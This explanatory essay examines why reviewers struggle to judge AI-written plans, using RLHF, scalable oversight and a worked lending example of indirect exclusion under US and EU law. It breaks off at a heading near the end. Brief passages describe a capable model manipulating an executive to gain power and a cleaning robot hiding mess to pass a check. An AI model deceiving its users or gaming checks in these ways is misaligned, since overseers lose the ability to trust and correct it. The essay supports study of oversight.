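# Judging the consequences of AI-written plans as AI systems become more capable

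## What is being judged when someone approves an AI-written plan?

An AI-written plan is a set of recommendations that an AI system produces for someone to carry out, such as a marketing strategy, a lending policy, or a schedule for closing branches. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond in writing to written requests. Usually, a human reviewer reads the plan and accepts or rejects it, either to help train the system or to decide whether to act on its advice.

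Much of the effort to make AI systems safe relies on these verdicts. If reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones, developers can train systems to write good ones and users can reject the rest. But whether a plan is good depends largely on what happens after someone carries it out, and the reviewer has to decide before then.

### Text, reasoning and consequences

A reviewer might be judging the plan's text, its reasoning, or its downstream consequences. Judging the text means checking whether it is clear, answers the request, and has the right facts and figures. The reasoning is the steps that lead from the evidence to the recommendations. The downstream consequences are what happens once someone carries out the plan, including to people who never see it.

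A recipe's consequences are easy to judge from its text. A cook who reads "200 grams of salt" in a recipe for a small loaf knows that the bread will be inedible. If the cook misses the error, they find out at supper. Testing the recipe uses a bag of flour, and anyone can repeat the test the next day.

Code is a harder case. A programmer can read it, follow its logic and run it, and running it settles a good deal within seconds, though not everything. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a chapter in a French AI safety centre's textbook, says that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one. A Sudoku grid, for example, takes much longer to fill than to check. The chapter gives software security as an important exception, because an attacker needs only one hole, while the person checking the software has to rule out every hole. A program can pass all the tests its author thought of and still leak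 customers' passwords a year later.

The gap is wider still for a business strategy. A reviewer can read it in an afternoon, and an analyst might need a week to go through the reasoning. But the consequences take years to appear, are mixed up with everything else that happens to the firm, and fall partly on people the reviewer will never meet. The firm also can't repeat those years without the strategy to see what difference it made. CeSIA calls tasks that lack a clear measure of success "fuzzy". A computer can score a game of Go as a win or a loss, but there is no such score for a good summary of a text, and a strategy is even fuzzier than a summary.

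In a hypothetical case, a lender asks an AI system how to raise its profits. The plan is well written and its forecasts are sound. It recommends favouring applicants who have lived at the same address for several years, because they default less often. The lender adopts the plan and its profits rise, but it also starts turning away many recent migrants, including some who would have repaid their loans. The plan never mentions migrants. A reviewer who judges the text finds nothing wrong, and one who judges the reasoning may not either, since it is correct about default rates. To see the problem, someone has to ask who will be refused and know enough about the applicants to answer.

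A better-known example appears in TIME's 2023 profile of Jan Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. A chief executive asks a model how to maximise her company's profits. If the model is GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful at the time, she can probably tell whether its suggestions would bankrupt her. A more capable successor might produce a plan too complex for her to evaluate. She could not tell before following it whether it would greatly increase her profits or whether the model was manipulating her to gain power for its own ends.

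The danger in the magazine's example comes from a system with an agenda, whereas the lender's system has none and does just what the lender asked. The victims also differ, and a chief executive has strong reason to look for signs of her own bankruptcy but much less reason to look for harm to strangers whose applications she will never read.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write consultancy proposals for ten business problems. In one problem, similar to the lender's request, a regional bank wanted a larger market presence and better margins. The researchers based it on the case of Countrywide Financial, an American lender that paid a settlement over discriminatory lending. Graders scored the written proposals for business value and ethics, but nobody carried them out.

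### Ratings in training

People first judge an AI system's outputs while developers are still building it. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) developed an early form of RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. A person repeatedly picked the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and the system learned a general rule for scoring behaviour from those choices.

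Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, across a broad range of written requests. They hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who first wrote good answers to sample requests. The model learned to imitate those answers.

Next, the model wrote several answers to the same request, and a labeller ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeller would prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points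 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make its estimates fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

People had little direct part in the last step, where the labellers' opinions reached the language model only through the reward model's imitation of them. The language model answered requests from a new set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from the version trained on the labellers' own answers.

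In this procedure, the AI answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends without anyone carrying anything out. Labellers can therefore only guess at the consequences from the text.

Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers for such guesses, having them mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class (a group that the law shields from discrimination). The lender's plan would pass both. Labellers were also asked whether the output gave harmful advice, and a labeller might flag the plan on that item, but only if they foresaw the harm. When avoiding harm conflicted with helpfulness to the user, who in this example would be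 the lender, the researchers prioritised helpfulness during training. They prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

The ratings were also noisy. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, where random choices would give 50, and they were comparing responses to everyday requests to write something, answer a question or suggest ideas. That figure is weak evidence of how well people would rate expert strategies, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

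Some of the people behind RLHF had a more ambitious idea of what a rating should capture. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, describes it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible strategy for alignment is for people to rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then to train the model to produce highly rated actions. Rating an action this way means forecasting its consequences. His reasons why simple versions might fail begin with "Evaluating consequences is hard", and he acknowledges that some things look fine but are bad. He sees this as a case for better feedback, perhaps from people and AI systems working together, and defends the basic structure.

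Leike said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that RLHF depends on the assumption that a person can tell which of two responses is better. He thought this was true for most of what ChatGPT did at the time, but he did not expect that to last.

### Sign-off in use

The other judgement comes after training, when a manager must decide whether to adopt a particular plan. A labeller's mistake is one among many thousands of ratings and shifts the model's behaviour only slightly, while a manager's mistaken approval puts a bad plan into effect. But the manager knows the firm and its clients, and can ask questions or try the plan in one branch first. The labeller has none of these advantages and may even misread what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues point out.

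Ten years ago this arrangement looked fairly safe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that systems which only output a recommendation to human users typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control industrial machinery directly. Their example of a recommending system was speech software, and the point is fair there because users can usually see when a transcript is wrong. It applies to strategies only if the person receiving them can recognise a bad one. If the manager cannot, the sign-off adds delay but not much protection.

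A person's position towards an automated system is usually described as *in the loop*, *on the loop* or *over the loop*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Reviewing overall performance is practical for large numbers of decisions, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. The lender's manager holds two of these positions without having chosen between them. She is in the loop when she approves the plan, which she does once. She is over the loop afterwards, when the residence rule decides thousands of applications and she sees only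 the totals, which look good.

Having a person make the decision does not guarantee an independent opinion. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, sometimes with an algorithm's risk score attached, and asked them to decide the case. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. Those participants had only one score per defendant to weigh. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users of language models have to evaluate long texts and code, often with no single correct answer to compare them with.

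### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods that aim to keep human judgement of AI work accurate when the work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as one of five practical safety problems and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The ideal test of the robot's work would be how happy the user is after inspecting it closely for a few hours. That would take too long to repeat for every training example, so developers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot could pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug, which a close inspection would reveal. One remedy they proposed was showing the robot the user's verdict from a close inspection on only a small fraction of its attempts, and having it learn which of the easier signals predict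 that verdict and when they stop doing so.

In that version, developers have a reliable way of judging, but it is too expensive to use often enough. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) instead emphasizes the difficulty of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what is being evaluated.

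An AI-written plan is also hard to judge because its results do not exist yet when a manager approves it. A few hours are enough to inspect the cleaned office because the cleaning is already done. With more time or expertise, the manager could forecast the plan's results better, but could not observe them before approving it.

People disagree about what else the term covers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leike used it for ways of having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, an assistant that points to a suspected bug makes the reviewer's job easier, since confirming one bug takes less work than finding them all. Others define the term much more broadly. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety benchmarks, lists arguments for and against the field and labels them all dubious. One argument against it is that the term amounts to getting superhuman systems to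 do what people want, and so is too broad to define a research area.

Whether anyone uses scalable oversight in production depends partly on how the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. But BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists constitutional AI as a scalable oversight technique, though it concedes that this is arguable. In constitutional AI, a model rates outputs against guidelines that people have written, and BlueDot notes that Anthropic uses this method to train its Claude models.

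Sources also disagree over whether the term covers only training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines the problem as one of providing accurate training supervision. BlueDot's definition also covers systems already in use, though BlueDot adds that the field has no clear consensus on this. The wider definition is more useful for plans because the lender's manager, who had no part in training the system that advised her, needs help with the judgement as much as any labeller does.

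## How can a business plan shut out clients without saying so?

Indirect exclusion happens when a plan shuts out a group through criteria that don't name the group but track who belongs to it. The lender's residence rule works this way because length of residence is a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for migrant status.

Lenders used such criteria long before AI systems advised them. The Lawyers' Committee's *ECOA Regulation B Comment* (2025), a civil rights group's submission to a US regulator, describes how creditors turned women down for lacking a credit history, which they also required of men, at a time when a married couple's history was usually in the husband's name.

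### Three rules and 10,000 applicants

Several mild rules can add up to a severe one, as this invented example shows. A lender has 10,000 applicants, 7,000 in group A and 3,000 in group B. Until now it has accepted them all, making an average profit of $100 on each. An AI system recommends accepting only people who have lived at one address for at least three years, use the lender's app, and are likely to cost little to serve. A reviewer would recognise the reason for each rule. Settled applicants default less often, app users need fewer staff, and clients who cost less to serve leave a wider margin.

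In group A, 90 per cent of people pass each rule, and in group B, 75 per cent do. The selection ratio is a group's acceptance rate divided by the highest acceptance rate of any group, so each rule gives group B a ratio of 75/90, or 0.83.

But applicants have to pass all three rules. If, within each group, passing one rule doesn't change an applicant's chance of passing the others, the combined pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent for group A and 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42.2 per cent for group B.

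| Rules applied | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 (100%) | 3,000 (100%) | 1.00 |
| One | 6,300 (90%) | 2,250 (75%) | 0.83 |
| Two | 5,670 (81%) | 1,688 (56.3%) | 0.69 |
| Three | 5,103 (72.9%) | 1,266 (42.2%) | 0.58 |

The lender now has 6,369 clients, and the average profit per client rises to $175. Total profit rises from $1 million to about $1.11 million. Under the plan, the lender has also refused 1,734 people in group B, well over half of the group.

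A manager could look at the refusals and still miss this difference, because the plan turns away more people in group A (1,897) than in group B. To see it, the manager would have to divide each group's refusals by the group's size, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race or national origin, with exceptions such as home loans, so a lender may have to estimate the make-up of its applicant pool from other data.

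The ratio of 0.58 also depends on the rules being independent. If the same people fail all three, the plan accepts 90 per cent of A and 75 per cent of B, and the ratio stays at 0.83. If nobody fails more than one rule, it accepts 70 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.36. A reviewer who knows only the separate pass rate for each rule therefore can't work out their combined effect without applicant records, which the plan's text does not contain.

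The plan refuses 3,631 people and raises profit by about $114,500. If it changes only who gets a loan, those people must have cost the lender about $32 each on average. A few large defaults could account for the whole loss, so most of the refused applicants could have been profitable clients, even though the average makes the plan look reasonable.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies use a rule of thumb from employment to decide when a selection ratio is low enough to worry about. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 per cent of the men who apply and 35 per cent of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

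Each of the lender's three rules has a ratio of 0.83, which is above this threshold, but the ratio for the whole plan is well below it. A reviewer who tested the rules one at a time would approve all three. Reviewers who follow the guidelines avoid this mistake because they test the overall selection process first, then examine its parts if the overall ratio is low.

Even so, the four-fifths rule is a crude measure. It compares acceptance rates, which can hide a large difference in refusal rates. One of the lender's rules passes the test on its own, yet it refuses 25 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A, so members of B are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. The guidelines also treat small samples with caution, because in a branch with ten applicants from group B, one decision moves the group's acceptance rate by ten percentage points.

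The ratio also doesn't show whether a requirement is justified. An employer with a low ratio could still defend a test by showing that it measured ability to do the job. Lenders sometimes borrow the threshold, but it was never a legal definition of discrimination in credit. The ratio also covers only the groups that someone thinks to compare. If group B consists of recent migrants and the reviewer compares men with women, the ratio may be close to 1.

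### Why proxies appear when a characteristic is off limits

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that keeping race, sex or migrant status out of the data often fails to prevent discrimination. If membership of a group helps to predict what a firm cares about, and the data contain no more direct measure of the reason, a system trained to predict well will rely on features that correlate with membership, even if nobody intends it to. They use the term proxy discrimination only for cases in which a neutral feature is useful to the firm at least partly because it correlates with group membership.

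The lender's app rule can show how this works. Suppose app users are no more profitable than other clients in their own group, but clients in group A bring in an average of $112 each and clients in group B bring in $72. The overall average is still $100. The 6,300 app users from A and 2,250 from B bring in an average of about $101 each, while the 700 non-users from A and 750 from B bring in about $91. A model without data on group membership will estimate that app use is worth about $10 a client, although the whole difference comes from group membership.

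If the model had data on group membership, app use would add nothing to its predictions. The model would also rely less on app use if it had data on the real cause of the gap between the groups. People in group B may take out smaller loans, for example, in which case loan size would be a better predictor. So removing a sensitive characteristic can make a model rely more on proxies, and adding relevant financial information can reduce that reliance.

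This argument is about models fitted to data. An AI system writing a plan might recommend the app rule without fitting a model, because it has read that other lenders profited from something similar. The rule would exclude the same people, but the firm would have no model to inspect.

Some proxies are easy to recognise. The Shift Project's *Business Model Red Flags*, a guide to the human rights risks of business models, lists ZIP code, age and marital status as categories landlords can use to hide housing adverts from certain groups. Regulators can ban a proxy by name once they know about it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name, presumably because it was so often in the husband's. If an applicant asks, the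 lender must also consider an account in a spouse's name that accurately reflects the applicant's own creditworthiness. But the rule doesn't mention whether an applicant uses an app or is cheap to serve, and a capable AI system can combine dozens of features that no regulator has thought about.

### Lawful, contested and unlawful exclusion

Almost every lending rule excludes somebody. Refusing people who cannot afford the repayments is legitimate and may spare them a default, but refusing them because of their race is unlawful in the United States and the European Union. The lender's plan falls in the disputed area between these two cases.

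*Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) separates unlawful harms from those that are usually legal but seem unfair. Its unlawful examples include redlining, which is denying credit to everyone in certain neighbourhoods, and a hiring tool that rejects candidates by birth year. Its unfair examples include not showing certain credit offers to members of certain groups, and a hiring tool that filters candidates by distance from work and so excludes people of colour. Ezzell adds that the classification may vary with the legal regime.

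The lender's reasons also matter, and they differ between the three rules. The number of years an applicant has lived at one address gives some indication of the risk of default, which a lender is supposed to assess. The cost of serving a client affects only the lender's margin. Someone who needs help at a branch counter may repay as reliably as anyone else, so a rule based on that cost is harder to defend to the people it excludes.

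### US law

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A disparate-impact claim instead challenges a neutral policy that falls much more heavily on a protected group and has no legitimate justification. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants, and the company had not shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work. In 2015 the court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

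Credit comes under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Regulation B implements. For almost fifty years Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so this order's effect on lenders depended on how the agencies responded.

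The CFPB, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the effects test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and finalized the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) justifies the change mainly by the wording of the statute. Employment law prohibits actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases describe results, whereas the credit statute only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the agency reads as referring to the lender's motives.

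Opponents replied that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself when it described disparate impact. They also cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB considered the report insufficient without matching words in the statute. It counted two federal appeals courts that had found that the act covers disparate impact and two more that had assumed so. It objected that the two findings came with little discussion and no analysis of the act's text.

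The agency also feared that lenders would consider race or sex to avoid lopsided figures, and would give up useful innovations because they could not predict the effect on each group. Critics pointed out that the agency gave no examples of lenders considering race or sex for this reason. They argued that disparate impact matters most for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The lender's plan supports this argument, since it excludes most of group B although nobody intended it to.

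Under a Regulation B rule in force since 21 July 2026, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The same three rules could therefore be lawful at one lender and unlawful at another, depending on why each adopted them.

The law is less clear when a lender learns about the exclusion later and keeps the rules for profit. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a constitutional case from 1979, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read Regulation B the same way, a manager who saw the ratio of 0.58 and carried on would probably not violate it.

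Migrants have even less protection than this suggests. National origin is a protected characteristic, but the CFPB's rules let a lender consider immigration status. The official commentary on those rules mentions "continued residence in the area" as a factor that may affect repayment, so the lender's residence rule is close to a practice the regulator expressly allows. If group B consisted mainly of women or Black applicants, the lender could not rely on that provision.

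People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. A mortgage lender using this plan would therefore run a legal risk that a car lender might not.

The courts may yet restore the effects test. Two nonprofit groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), one of the companies, SolasAI, develops software for detecting bias in credit models, so it has both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the deadline for the last written arguments. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration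 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a state association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026.

### EU law

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and still prohibits both. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. A firm can defend the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers services offered to the public, including loans. A 2004 directive applies a similar test to sex discrimination.

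A business plan can shut out clients even if nobody intends it to. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The court accepted that as a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to examine whether the practice was necessary and whether its disadvantages were out of proportion to the aim.

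Reducing defaults is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the lender had an alternative to the residence rule. If the lender could use income and payment records to predict default just as well while refusing fewer people in group B, the rule would not be necessary and the lender would probably lose.

But the directive protects racial and ethnic origin, and recent migrants may have many different origins. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from a car buyer whose driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. He was a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. A claim on behalf of a group described only as "recent migrants" could fail for the same reason.

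A consumer credit directive adopted in 2023 offers them somewhat more protection. From 20 November 2026, it prohibits discrimination by nationality or place of residence against people who live legally in the EU, though lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify this. A rule about years at one address does not mention nationality, so the question of whether it acts as a proxy would come up again.

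### When more lending does harm

If the manager discovers the exclusion and wants to correct it, she could raise group B's acceptance rate to match group A's by lending to another 921 people in group B. Whether that helps them depends on how many can repay.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this problem. Every applicant has a credit score, and the score determines the chance of repayment. The lender decides which scores to accept in each group. Borrowers who repay see their scores rise, borrowers who default see them fall, and the scores of people who are refused stay the same. If p is the chance of repayment, a borrower's expected change in score is

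p × (gain after repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss after defaulting).

The change in a group's average score is the sum of these expected changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

In their simulations, repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting took away 150. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying would gain 30 points on average, while one with a 60 per cent chance would lose 15. Borrowers break even on average when their chance of repaying is two in three. As a lender works its way down from the best applicants in a group, the group's average score rises at first. Once the next borrower's chance of repaying is below two in three, each further loan lowers the average, and enough of these loans leave it lower than if nobody in the group had borrowed.

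The researchers compared three lending policies. The first simply maximises profit. The second, demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates for the two groups. The third, equal opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates among those who would repay. They assumed that a default costs the lender relatively more than it costs the borrower, so the lender stops lending before its loans start to harm borrowers on average. For example, a lender that loses four dollars on a default for every dollar it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment to break even.

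Under that assumption, maximising profit never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score, although it may raise the average less than a more generous policy would. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the average, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. Demographic parity lowers the average when one group's scores are so much lower that equal approval rates force the lender far past the break-even point.

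The lender's ratio of 0.58 therefore does not measure how much harm the refusals did, and a ratio of 1.00 would not show that the harm had stopped. The correction helps the additional 921 people if each has an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If the chance is 60 per cent, the manager's attempt to be fair would lower their scores.

The model probably understates the harm of refusal. It covers one round of lending and counts refusal as no loss to the applicant. In practice, a refused applicant may go to a more expensive lender, miss the chance to build a credit history, or go without a car to get to work, and a credit score captures little of this.

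Liu and colleagues also considered inaccurate scores. If a group's scores understate its members' real chances of repaying, a profit-maximising lender will lend them too little, and equal acceptance rates have more room to help. Understated scores may be common. The Shift Project cites a 2021 study in which credit-scoring tools were 5 to 10 per cent less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers, partly because lenders had less data about them. Lower accuracy can mean errors in either direction, so the manager would still need to find out how many of the refused applicants could have repaid. She cannot learn this from her own records, because people who never got a loan have no repayments to record.

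## Why do consequences get harder to judge as systems become more capable?

The lender's plan has only three rules, and a reviewer with the applicants' records could work out their combined effect in an afternoon. More capable systems can write longer plans, draw on knowledge the reviewer lacks, and recommend things nobody has tried. As people trust these systems with bigger decisions, the effects reach more people outside the firm and take longer to appear. And the number of plans grows faster than the time reviewers have to read them.

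### Longer, more expert and less familiar plans

Suppose a later system gives the lender a 150-page plan with 20 rules for accepting applicants. Each rule is milder than the original three, with 99 per cent of group A and 97 per cent of group B passing it, a selection ratio of 0.98. But if the rules are independent, 81.8 per cent of group A and 54.4 per cent of group B pass all 20, so the ratio for the whole plan is 0.66, well below four-fifths.

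Looking for bad combinations of rules by reading them is slow, because three rules make only three pairs, but 20 rules make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Running all the rules on past applicants' records avoids that search, but it misses effects from other parts of the plan. For example, a chapter on saving costs might include closing the branches where people without the app apply, and those people would then never become applicants.

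A plan's length depends only partly on the system's capability. Even a weak system can write 150 pages, but a reviewer can reject a muddled plan after reading five. If a capable system writes 150 pages that are consistent and mostly right, the reviewer may have to read them all to find one problem.

AI research shows how quickly people can hand over large amounts of work. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that Claude Code was writing almost all of the company's research code, and that Claude could carry out standard research procedures mostly by itself. At the start of 2025, people were still writing most of the code by hand. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure how long a task the system can complete.

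Even a short plan can be hard to judge when it relies on expert knowledge. A system might recommend lending only to applicants who receive their wages through one of six named banks, because those banks' customers repay more reliably. The manager may not know that the six banks rarely open accounts for recent migrants. A specialist in migrants' finances would spot the problem at once, so the difficulty can arise as soon as a system has more relevant knowledge than the person approving its plan, even if it doesn't have more than every human.

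In the same essay, Leike offers the reassurance that people can still read and understand what models produce, but he was writing about researchers who check work in their own field. He expects even that to end once models are so capable that people no longer understand what the models are doing on many tasks. Improving a model would then be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

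A reviewer can judge a familiar plan by what happened the last time someone tried it, but an AI system may recommend something with no such history, such as pricing loans by how applicants scroll through a form. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives a simpler example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because more of their new ideas are promising enough that a reviewer can't simply dismiss them.

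### Bigger decisions and more of them

How long a plan's effects take to appear depends mainly on what people ask for. A firm that was happy with an AI system's adverts may next ask it for a ten-year lending strategy. Greater capability makes that request sensible, but the effects take longer to appear because the firm chose to use the system for longer-term work.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one within seconds, they can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions. Profit has some of these properties, since people mostly agree on how to count it and can compare two totals, but it arrives late and has many causes. Harm to people whom the lender refuses has almost none of them. People disagree about which refusals are unjust, and the lender has no record of what happened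 to the applicants afterwards.

Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If this is right, systems will become good at raising profits sooner than at foreseeing harm to strangers. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he acknowledges that benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence and leaves open how fast systems improve at tasks that nobody has found a way to score.

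Wider use also affects more people outside the firm. If one lender adopts the residence rule, a recent migrant can apply somewhere else. But if most lenders take advice from the same AI model, the other lenders may have the same rule. Each lender's reviewer sees one plan with a moderate effect, and nobody reviews the combined effect of all the plans.

Finally, AI-written plans cost little to produce, so firms can ask for far more of them. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each plan if she receives ten a week. If she receives 400, she has six minutes for each, even if the plans are no harder to judge than before. This loss of review time comes almost entirely from wider use of AI systems.

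More reviewers would help with the workload but not with mistakes they all make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses using AI agents for safety research, much of which lacks clear criteria for success. It warns that human judgement of such work is systematically flawed, so errors could go unnoticed even if no AI system attempts sabotage. When ten people review a plan, their random mistakes partly cancel out. But if all ten look at the profit forecast and none asks who will be refused, they will all approve the residence rule.

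### Is checking easier than doing?

These difficulties would matter less if checking a plan were always much easier than writing one. Leike argued for this principle with everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time those employees spend working, and he argues that promoting and firing people would be pointless if the assessments were no better than chance.

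His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total. Two committees that judged the same papers still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, which he considers very high for so little effort.

The committees' agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would both accept 6.25 per cent and both reject 56.25 per cent, so they would agree on 62.5 per cent. The committees did better than that, so their reviews carried some information. But two committees can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike claims only that reviewers can tell which papers will get into NeurIPS, and he doubts whether conference papers necessarily advance knowledge.

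Leike also appeals to mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Suppose someone has 100 invoices and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly $10,000. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up. Finding one may be much harder, because there are more than 10³⁰ possible selections. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, although nobody has proved it.

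The comparison helps only with problems like those in NP, whose solutions are by definition quick to check. Other problems are easier to solve than to check. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, for example, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Defenders of the principle can reasonably reply that a client who wants a program that stops can demand one that obviously does and reject the rest. The lender's manager could likewise reject every plan she can't follow. But she would lose any plan whose advantage lies in its complexity, and the three rules would still pass because each is easy to follow.

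Leike accepts that there are exceptions to the principle that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the encrypted file as one. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said the real question was whether the principle fails for tasks people care about. He thought it held for academic research.

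Checking work is less likely to be easier than producing it when a single hidden flaw is enough to do harm, as in software security. To confirm that a lender's plan excludes nobody unfairly, a manager has to check every group that might matter. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether an applicant is over 60 or rents a home, already make 1,024 combinations. Leike suggests that rewriting a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it, if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. The manager is in a similar position because she can't try the plan before adopting it, though nobody has deliberately hidden a flaw in it.

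The principle is also doubtful when there is no test for success. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing a test in advance, as a teacher does with an answer key. A lender could decide which groups to compare before asking for a plan. The reviewer could then test for some kinds of exclusion, but not for kinds nobody had thought of.

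Leike's own example of a market where evaluation is hard, nutritional supplements, may be the closest to business plans. Buyers can't tell what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, so they can only take them and see how they feel. He says low-quality products often flood the market.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask

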